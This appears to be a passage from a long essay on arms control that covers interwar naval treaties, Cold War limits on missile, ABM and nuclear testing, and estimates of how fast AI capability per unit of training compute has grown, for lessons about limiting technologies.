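The three largest navies tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed, partly because Britain insisted on having more of them than anyone else. They succeeded in London in 1930. The treaty text on NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* divides cruisers by gun calibre, with the line at 6.1 inches, and gives each navy a total for both kinds:

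| Navy | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
| Britain and its dominions | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

The United States could also replace any of its last three 8-inch cruisers with 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers. In effect, the negotiators treated 10,000 tons of the more powerful type as equal to about 15,000 tons of the weaker one. This was a rough adjustment for capability per ton, though the ratio came from bargaining rather than from measuring fighting power.

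A cruiser with 6-inch guns could still displace 10,000 tons, and navies that had used up their allowance for cruisers with 8-inch guns began to build large ships with many smaller guns. Japan laid down the Mogami in 1931, the first of four ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. The American Brooklyn class, which Naval Gazing (2019) describes as a product of the London Treaty, carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

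These ships gave up less firepower than the calibre suggests. An American 6-inch gun of the period fired a 130-pound shell about eight times a minute, while an 8-inch gun fired a 260-pound shell three or four times a minute. The weight of shells per minute was therefore roughly:

- Brooklyn: 15 guns × 8 rounds × 130 pounds = 15,600 pounds
- Pensacola: 10 guns × 3 to 4 rounds × 260 pounds = 7,800 to 10,400 pounds

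The 8-inch shell could pierce thicker armour from further away, so the Brooklyn was not stronger in every respect. But limiting calibre had clearly not limited firepower in proportion.

Unlike the earlier rush to 8-inch cruisers, the move to large 6-inch cruisers took place under a limit on total tonnage, so building bigger cruisers meant building fewer of them. At their declared weight of 8,500 tons each, the four Mogamis used up 34,000 of Japan's 100,450 tons.

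### Carriers and their aircraft

The Washington Treaty let each navy build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons by converting capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and Kaga. These were the largest carriers in the world, and they gave both navies early practice in handling big air groups. The treaty's ban on most of the battlecruisers then under construction had made their hulls available for carriers, whose aircraft would later sink battleships.

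The tonnage limits on carriers worked as written. By the mid-1930s the United States had committed about 120,000 of its 135,000 tons, so it designed the Wasp at 14,700 tons to fit what was left. However, the 1922 definition covered only carriers above 10,000 tons. Japan planned the Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons, which would have kept the ship out of Japan's carrier total. The London Treaty closed this gap by redefining a carrier as any ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

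No clause limited the aircraft themselves. Between 1922 and 1941 they developed from fragile biplanes into bombers that could sink a battleship from beyond the range of any gun, so each ton of carrier became more capable. In December 1941 six Japanese carriers launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor and sank or damaged all eight American battleships there. The historian John Maurer points out in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that the battleships the treaty had regulated became the main targets.

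The treaties were only partly responsible for this. Aircraft improved mostly because of better engines and airframes, which armies and airlines also wanted, so carriers would have become more dangerous under any naval treaty. Limits on battleships also did not push every navy towards carriers. Costlow cites a study of British naval aviation which found that expectations of further arms cuts made it harder for the Royal Navy to ask for carriers and aircraft.

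### Germany's Deutschland class

Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty. The Treaty of Versailles let Germany replace its few old battleships with armoured ships of at most 10,000 tons but did not limit the calibre of their guns. The Allies expected Germany to build slow ships for coastal defence or something like a cruiser.

Germany designed a long-range raider instead and built three of the class. The Deutschland, laid down in 1929, carried six 11-inch guns, and its diesel engines could take it 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Its builders saved weight by welding much of the hull rather than riveting it. At 26 to 28 knots it could escape from most battleships, and its guns outranged those of any treaty cruiser. When it entered service in 1933, Britain had only three ships that could both catch and outgun it.

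The Deutschland would have been a capital ship under the Washington definitions because its guns exceeded 8 inches. Germany could build it because two treaties used the same 10,000-ton figure for different purposes, and only one of them also limited gun calibre. France responded by laying down the 26,500-ton battleship Dunkerque in 1932, using replacement rights it retained under the Washington and London treaties.

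### Lawful design and cheating

Some of these ships also weighed more than their governments admitted.

| Class | First laid down | Declared tons | Actual tons | Main guns | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myōkō (Japan) | 1924 | 10,000 | about 11,600 | ten 7.9-inch | 4 |
| Pensacola (United States) | 1926 | 9,100 | 9,100 | ten 8-inch | 2 |
| Deutschland (Germany) | 1929 | 10,000 | at least 10,600 | six 11-inch | 3 |
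| Mogami (Japan) | 1931 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | fifteen 6.1-inch | 4 |

The Pensacola was lawful in every respect. The Mogami's fifteen guns were also lawful, but the ship exceeded both its declared weight and the 10,000-ton limit. Japan replaced those guns with ten 8-inch ones from 1939, after the treaties had lapsed, so the change broke no rule. The Deutschland's guns and diesels complied with Versailles, but the ship was 600 tons over the limit.

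Part of the excess was probably weight that builders added during construction, which happens to honest designers too, but reporting the old figure afterwards was still deceptive. Japan's ceiling of 108,400 tons for 8-inch cruisers equals four ships at 7,100 tons and eight at 10,000, so the London Treaty adopted the false weights.

A few cases fall in between. The United States listed the Lexington at 33,000 tons, but the ship weighed about 36,000. The navy openly justified the difference with the clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection on existing ships. That reading was strained, because the clause covers reconstruction and the Lexington was still under construction when the treaty was signed.

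The treaties provided for no inspectors. Governments told each other the tonnage and main dimensions of new ships, but had no way to weigh a rival's cruiser. Guns were much easier to check, because any visitor to a port could count them and estimate their size. The calibre limits seem to have held until the treaties expired, while several ships exceeded the tonnage limits by 10 or 15 percent.

### Whether the treaties worked

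The case for the treaties rests mainly on battleships. Dingman writes that navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed and that finance ministers slashed defence budgets. He adds that historians now generally agree the treaties reduced spending and improved relations while they lasted. The London conference extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936 and removed nine more of them from the three largest fleets.

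After Britain laid down its two permitted battleships in 1922, neither it nor the United States started another until 1937. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, nevertheless calls the ten-year pause in battleship construction a fiction. The treaty did have exceptions, including the two British ships and the replacement rights of France and Italy. Its 35,000-ton limit also cut the size of ships, since Japan's cancelled Amagi class would have displaced about 40,000 tons.

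It is harder to say how much of this restraint came from the treaty. Costlow argues that arms control mostly confirms decisions governments have already made. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to plan on ten years without a major war. Japan had a plan for sixteen modern capital ships, but its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted there was no chance of building them all. The treaty probably still mattered, because each government found it easier to stop when the others stopped too, and because some of the ships it cancelled were already under construction.

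Competition did move to other classes, as critics say, but on a smaller scale. The 108,400 tons that Japan declared for its 8-inch cruisers equalled about three battleships of the maximum size. The cruisers could not do a battleship's work, since their shells weighed about an eighth as much and their armour was thin. The limits on each cruiser therefore restricted how far it could substitute for the ships that the treaty had removed. SALT I put no comparable limit on the warheads each missile could carry.

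The lesson for limits on other technologies is fairly narrow. Per-unit limits roughly held for the properties and classes that the treaties named, but navies put their effort into whatever the treaties left unlimited or defined differently. They turned first to cruisers, whose total was not limited, then to 6-inch cruisers of the old maximum size, and to aircraft throughout.

Negotiators could close such gaps, but only among countries that still wanted limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and its delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March. Its text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, barred new battleships of the main type below 17,500 tons, which ruled out another Deutschland, and limited new cruisers with 6-inch guns to 8,000 tons. It also cut battleship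 guns to 14 inches on the condition that Japan agreed, but Japan refused and the limit rose to 16 inches. In November 1937 Japan laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

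## Limits that took effect when a weapon was tested

The naval treaties limited finished ships, which no government could weigh from outside. Several Cold War agreements applied at an earlier stage, when a country tested a weapon. They covered nuclear explosions from 1963, missile defences from 1972 and the number of warheads on each missile from 1979. The negotiators expected that a country would not deploy, or at least not rely on, a weapon it had never tested.

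### Why a flight test is a good place for a limit

A long-range missile test is hard to hide. Satellites detect the heat of the engine, and radars on land and on ships track the missile for thousands of kilometres. Foreign listening posts can record its telemetry, the measurements it radios to its engineers. When the bus of a MIRV missile changes course and releases a re-entry vehicle, radar can pick up the extra object.

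A deployed missile reveals much less than a test does, because a nose cone covers its warheads. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), one silo might hold a single warhead or more than a dozen. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in the Congressional Record in 1969 that each country could police a test ban on its own, but that a limit on deployed warheads would require detailed inspections.

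Tests also give early warning. The Soviet Union had nearly two years to respond between the first Minuteman III flight and the first deployment.

Armed forces want many tests before they trust a missile. Suppose every flight succeeds. After n flawless flights, a planner can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

- after 7 flights, below about 35 percent
- after 28 flights, below about 10 percent

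A country that stopped after seven flights could not rule out that a third of its missiles would fail. That uncertainty matters most to a country planning a surprise attack on enemy silos, because nearly every warhead has to work and land accurately. Retaliation against cities can succeed even if many missiles fail. A test limit therefore holds back first-strike weapons more than weapons meant only for deterrence.

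A limit on testing does not stop a country from building a weapon simple enough to work untested. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first test-firing the design, because its physicists were confident that it would work. South Africa later built six uranium bombs without a test explosion. A test limit is also weak wherever people will use a product after little testing. This may be true of AI models, and what counts as a test is less clear for them than for weapons.

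### The proposed ban on MIRV flight tests

In 1969 Gerard Smith's arms control agency proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop flight-testing multiple warheads, provided that the Soviet Union also started no new launchers. This would have restrained both the number of launchers and the capability of each one. The test ban would have stopped the American MIRV programme before the military trusted the weapon, and the Soviet programme at a much earlier stage. Each further test reduced what a ban could achieve. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman tests with MIRVs and planned 21 more within a year, according to a White House memorandum that Kieninger cites. The House report put the "point of no return" at the moment when one side had tested enough to trust its MIRVs, because the other side would then have to assume that it was deploying them. In October 1969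 the report found no firm evidence that either country had reached that point. Five months later, in the State Department memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) judged that the United States could stop testing and still deploy MIRVs with confidence. From then on a test ban would have constrained mainly the Soviet Union, and Spiers saw that Moscow might refuse it for that reason.

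The ban would also have needed to cover more than MIRVs. The House report listed several ways to cheat, such as releasing only one re-entry vehicle from a MIRV bus or hiding the release in a cloud of chaff (metal strips that confuse radar). Spiers wanted to forbid flight tests of every kind of multiple warhead and allow other missile tests only if they were announced and held on agreed ranges.

A ban that broad would have affected weapons already in service. General Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs objected to Smith's plan in a memorandum to the Defense Secretary, *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems* (Wheeler, 1969). He pointed out that the plan would halt routine tests of the Polaris A3, the submarine missile that made up most of the American deterrent at sea. The A3 carried clustered warheads, so the ban would have covered it. Wheeler accepted that the United States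 could detect full-range MIRV tests if the Soviets kept to their usual methods, but he was less sure it could detect tests that used other methods.

Neither government made an offer that the other was likely to accept. In April 1970 the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of multiple warheads, with on-site inspection. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections so that the Soviet Union would refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up and left the United States unable to verify compliance. The failure of these talks is therefore weak evidence about whether a test ban could have worked.

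Potter (1977) called it a persistent myth about SALT that the chance for a verifiable MIRV ban had passed by 1970. He was at least partly right, because negotiators found useful limits to place on MIRV tests after both countries had deployed MIRVs.

### The ABM Treaty

A missile defence, or anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, tracks incoming warheads with radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the other half of SALT I, allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in 1974 reduced this to one site. These limits were low compared with what each country might have built. Spiers reported that the United States planned to have 879 ABM launchers by the end of 1977, and that without a treaty the Soviet Union could have up to 2,100 by the end of the decade.

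Unlike the launcher freeze, the treaty also banned the main ways of making each counted unit more capable. Some of these rules appear in the agreed statements that the two delegations initialled with the treaty, published in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

| Provision | What it barred | What could otherwise have grown |
|---|---|---|
| Article V, first paragraph | Developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles | Defences outside the permitted sites |
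| Article V, second paragraph | Developing, testing or deploying launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly | Shots per launcher |
| Agreed Statement E | Developing, testing or deploying interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead | Warheads per interceptor |
| Article VI | Giving other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode" | Defences built from uncounted equipment |
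| Agreed Statement D | Deploying defences based on "other physical principles" before the parties had agreed on limits | Substitutes for the counted components |

Agreed Statement E banned multiple warheads on interceptors, but the Interim Agreement allowed them on offensive missiles. The same negotiators worked on both at the same time, so they could ban multiple warheads when both governments wanted to. It helped that neither country was about to deploy a multiple-warhead interceptor, whereas the United States already had MIRVs in its silos.

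The rule on testing "in an ABM mode" dealt with anti-aircraft missiles. Both countries had these missiles, which the treaty did not count, and better versions might have been able to hit incoming warheads. Satellite photographs could not show whether a given missile had this ability, but other sensors could detect a test of it.

The ABM Treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode," and in April 1972 the American delegation issued its own definition. A missile would count if, for example, it flew against a target that moved like a strategic missile, or climbed higher than it needed to for use against aircraft. A radar would count if it measured such a target during re-entry. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar of the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking missiles during tests. It raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the permanent body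 for such complaints, and the activity stopped. The two sides agreed on a common definition in 1978. Under that definition, published as *Standing Consultative Commission*, an attempted interception in which an ABM radar guided the interceptor counted even if it failed.

The treaty let each country keep up to 15 launchers at its test ranges and develop better interceptors and radars for its permitted site. Each of the 100 interceptors could therefore become more capable, but only within the designs the treaty allowed.

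### The dispute over new technology

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, soon called the Strategic Defense Initiative, to find ways of destroying missiles in flight. Some involved lasers in space. Article V of the 1972 ABM Treaty banned testing of space-based defences, but lawyers disagreed about whether it applied to technologies that did not exist when the treaty was signed.

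Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in October 1985 that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test ABM systems based on new technologies, a view that became known as the broad interpretation. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under the broad interpretation, Article V covered only those components, and only Agreed Statement D governed new technologies. Because Statement D refers to deployment, this reading left testing unrestricted. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended the broad interpretation, arguing that the treaty clearly treated advanced technologies differently and that American officials had spoken imprecisely in 1972.

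The narrow interpretation relies on a different part of Article II, which defines an ABM system by its purpose, to counter strategic missiles. The word "currently" introduces a list of components that existed at the time. On this reading, Article V banned tests of any space-based defence, whatever physical principles it used, and Statement D covered new technologies at fixed sites on land. Smith and most of the other American negotiators held this view.

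The narrow reading is more convincing. Under the broad one, the treaty would have banned tests of a rocket interceptor in space but allowed tests of a laser that did the same job better. The drafters wanted to prevent a nationwide defence, so they had no reason to treat the two differently.

The administration insisted that the broad reading was legally correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one. The limit held largely because Congress then refused to pay for tests that went further. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

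Article XV of the ABM Treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush, who wanted a defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a missile, because they might have broken the treaty's testing rules. A limit on tests constrains a government years before it has anything to deploy, so it also gives a government that wants the weapon a reason to leave early.

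After the withdrawal, the United States worked on weapons the treaty had banned. In 2004 the Missile Defense Agency hired Lockheed Martin to develop an interceptor carrying several small kill vehicles that would each steer into a different target. Agreed Statement E had prohibited such interceptors. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2009. In November 2020 an interceptor fired from a ship destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile, a test that Article V would have forbidden.

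### SALT II's rules on flight tests

By 1979 both countries had deployed MIRVs, so the SALT II negotiators could no longer prevent their deployment. The treaty classified launchers by how their missiles had been tested. Under the agreed statements in *SALT II* (1979), a missile type that had flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles counted as a MIRV missile even if it had also flown with one, as the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had. The Soviet Union also agreed to count every intercontinental missile launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as a MIRV launcher, although some held single-warhead missiles.

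The treaty also limited warheads per missile. An existing type of land-based missile could carry no more than the largest number it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. Submarine missiles of every type shared a limit of 14, the most that either country had tested on any of them. The agreed statements list these test records:

| Missile | Country | Based | Most re-entry vehicles tested |
|---|---|---|---|
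| Minuteman III | United States | On land | 7 |
| Poseidon | United States | On submarines | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | On submarines | 7 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | On land | 4 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | On land | 6 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | On land | 10 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | On submarines | 7 |

The United States had never deployed the Minuteman III with more than three warheads, and it promised not to test or deploy it with more.

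The rule mattered most for the SS-18, the largest missile on the list, which American officials thought could lift 20 or 30 smaller warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for it, so the limit of ten warheads per missile kept the force to 3,080 warheads instead of a possible 6,160 to 9,240. This limit on capability per unit depended only on test flights, which each side could watch.

Several other rules protected this limit. The negotiators counted every manoeuvre a bus made to aim and release a warhead, even if it released none. This dealt with the trick that had worried the House subcommittee ten years earlier. They also barred existing types of MIRV missile from carrying warheads lighter than the lightest that type had already carried, because lighter warheads would have left room for more. If an existing land-based missile carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the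 warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise a country could have tested a missile with one small warhead and used the spare capacity for more warheads later.

The treaty allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of land-based missile, with no more than ten warheads. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, or if it had different fuel or a different number of stages.

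Photographs do not show a missile's throw-weight, so foreign analysts worked it out partly from telemetry, which includes measurements such as the missile's acceleration. Each side could encrypt this data unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This exception was hard to apply, because a government that complained it needed a particular signal might have to reveal which signals its listening posts could read.

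The Soviet Union began testing the SS-25 in the early 1980s and described it as a modernised SS-13. The United States replied that it was a second new type, because its throw-weight was more than 5 percent greater than the SS-13's, and complained that encryption made the missile harder to assess. They never settled the dispute. START I later banned encryption in most flight tests and required the parties to exchange their recordings.

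President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). The limit of ten warheads on the SS-18 seems to have lasted longer, since START I used the same number in 1991.

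Even full compliance would have left room for more warheads. The treaty text published by the American Presidency Project allows each side 1,200 launchers for MIRV missiles. A side that put all its MIRV missiles on submarines, with 14 warheads on each, could in principle have had 16,800 warheads. Neither side planned anything like that, but limits based on past tests could only stop improvements that nobody had tested yet.

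### Limits on nuclear explosions

Other treaties limited tests of the nuclear warheads themselves. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without signing a treaty and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1969 Wheeler cited this history to argue against any moratorium on missile tests, saying that the Soviets had given no warning and then carried out 113 explosions within a year. He left out that President Dwight Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing at the end of 1959.

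The negotiations for a complete ban stalled over underground tests. An explosion in the air produces a flash and radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and by 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In August 1963 the three governments avoided the dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but leaving underground tests legal.

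The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Roughly 1,500 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground, most of them after the treaty. American laboratories tested the warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon underground, so the treaty did not hinder MIRVs. It had more effect on very large bombs, which were hard to test underground, and on the research missile defence designers needed into how high-altitude explosions disrupt radar.

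In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They intended to check this limit with seismometers. The strength of the seismic signal rises with the logarithm of the explosive yield, roughly as

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

where a depends on the rock. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits vibrations well. The rock under the American site in Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of them. The same explosion therefore produces a stronger distant signal in Kazakhstan, by perhaps 0.4 of a unit. An analyst who applies the Nevada value of a to a Soviet test overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like one of about 510.

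American analysts knew about this problem but disagreed about how large the correction should be. Even with a good correction, the government put the remaining uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments about Soviet cheating.

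To deal with the uncertainty, each government measured an explosion at the other's test site in 1988, using a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed gives the yield to within about 30 percent. A 1990 protocol allowed such measurements for large tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

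The 150-kiloton threshold did not stop new designs either. In a modern warhead, a small fission bomb called the primary sets off a larger second stage, called the secondary. Designers could stay within the threshold by testing the primary at full power and the secondary at reduced power. The United States developed the W88, which has a yield of about 475 kilotons, under this limit. A lower threshold would have restricted design more, but seismologists in 1974 would have found compliance harder to check.

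### The comprehensive ban and simulation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates and can detect explosions well below one kiloton in most of the world. However, international inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

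Testing has nevertheless almost stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, told the UN General Assembly that there had been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty can't be the whole explanation, because Russia, Britain and the United States had each stopped testing by the end of 1992.

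The United States replaced nuclear test explosions with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Its laboratories simulate warheads on supercomputers and check the results against experiments. In some of these, called subcritical experiments, chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratory directors assess the arsenal every year and have not so far called for a return to nuclear explosive testing.

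This approach has worked well for maintaining and modifying old designs. Around 2020, the United States deployed a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead without a nuclear test. But the approach has not shown that simulation can replace testing for a radically new design. The last new American warhead design was the W88, which entered service around 1990, and the next one planned, the W93, is supposed to use already tested nuclear components.

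The simulations depend on data from more than 1,000 American explosions. China has carried out only 45, and a country starting from nothing has none. North Korea's tests grew from less than one kiloton in 2006 to more than 100 in 2017, which suggests that testing still mattered to a newcomer. A test ban therefore restrains newcomers more than countries with long testing records, just as a MIRV test ban in 1970 would have mainly restrained the Soviet Union. That helps explain why the United States could stop testing while giving up little, and why India called the comprehensive test ban discriminatory.

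### Nuclear testing in 2026

The restraint on explosions has become less secure. In late October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons tests and already conducts many without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

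Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out secret tests, which they deny. As of the start of September 2026, no government had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that a new test could lead other countries to test in response.

The accusations are hard to settle because they concern very small or muffled explosions. If a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity, the air in the cavity absorbs part of the shock, so much less energy passes into the surrounding rock. This is called decoupling, and in theory it can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, making a one-kiloton explosion look like one of about 14 tons. The cavity must be in suitable rock, and radioactive gas may still leak out. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up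 A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 1 October 2026) reports that the United States imitated such a test with conventional explosives to get better at detecting the kind of testing that China is alleged to be doing.

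## How fast a unit of compute has gained in capability

Between early 1970 and June 1979, the average number of separately aimed warheads per American launcher rose from 1.0 to 4.3, or about 17 percent a year. The counterpart for AI is growth in capability per FLOP of training compute, for which central estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. At threefold a year, capability per FLOP would grow as much in about 16 months as warheads per launcher did in those nine years.

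Adding warheads to a missile is only loosely comparable to making compute more efficient. Three warheads threaten three targets, but a threefold gain in efficiency means only that one FLOP does what previously took three. How much more a model can then do depends on how much its capability improves with extra compute.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. If a given test score took 10^25 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^24 the next, efficiency grew fivefold. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

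Language models are harder to track because no single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, covers a long period. A benchmark that older models fail completely may be too easy for the best models a year or two later. Companies also rarely publish how much compute they used.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes two ways of working with such data. The direct way is to pick a score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and draw a line through those models. Often only a few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

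The other way is to write an equation that links capability, compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the equation describes the relationship.

### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The 95 percent interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

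*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with worn-out benchmarks by combining 38 of them into one scale. It gives each of 179 models a capability score C and relates the score to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k shows how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute alone. The average was k = 0.168. The researchers then used this k to work out b for the other models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of:

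exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. A smaller k means compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more, so the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to ninefold if it is based on the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

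The same data allow a rough estimate of how much a freeze on training compute would have slowed progress. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and the central estimate is that better algorithms and data would have added 0.3 of that with compute held fixed, so progress would have slowed by a little under half. The range for the fixed-compute gain is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the slowdown could have been anywhere from a tenth to four fifths.

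The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. He drew a separate trend line for each of a dozen score levels. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each line fell 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

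A more recent experiment found much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch, combining each year's published training recipe with each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year when both improved together. Over the whole period, better data alone raised efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes alone raised it 3.7-fold.

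| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catching up with known capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60× (overall view 20×) | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

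The ranges are not strictly comparable. Patel and Han's range is narrow because it covers only the statistical noise in their experiment, while Scher's and Epoch AI's reflect how unsure they are about the true rate.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference is between frontier progress and catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is how much less compute it takes to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much capability better methods add when a developer is trying to do something no model has done.

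Catching up is usually easier than getting there first. Followers know the goal is attainable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher's check on his own method includes an example. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But Alibaba distilled the newer model partly from larger Qwen3 models, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for those larger models.

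Catch-up estimates also depend on which model reaches a level first. If that model used compute inefficiently, the next one to reach the level makes algorithmic progress look faster than it was. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, but still thought Scher's figures were somewhat high.

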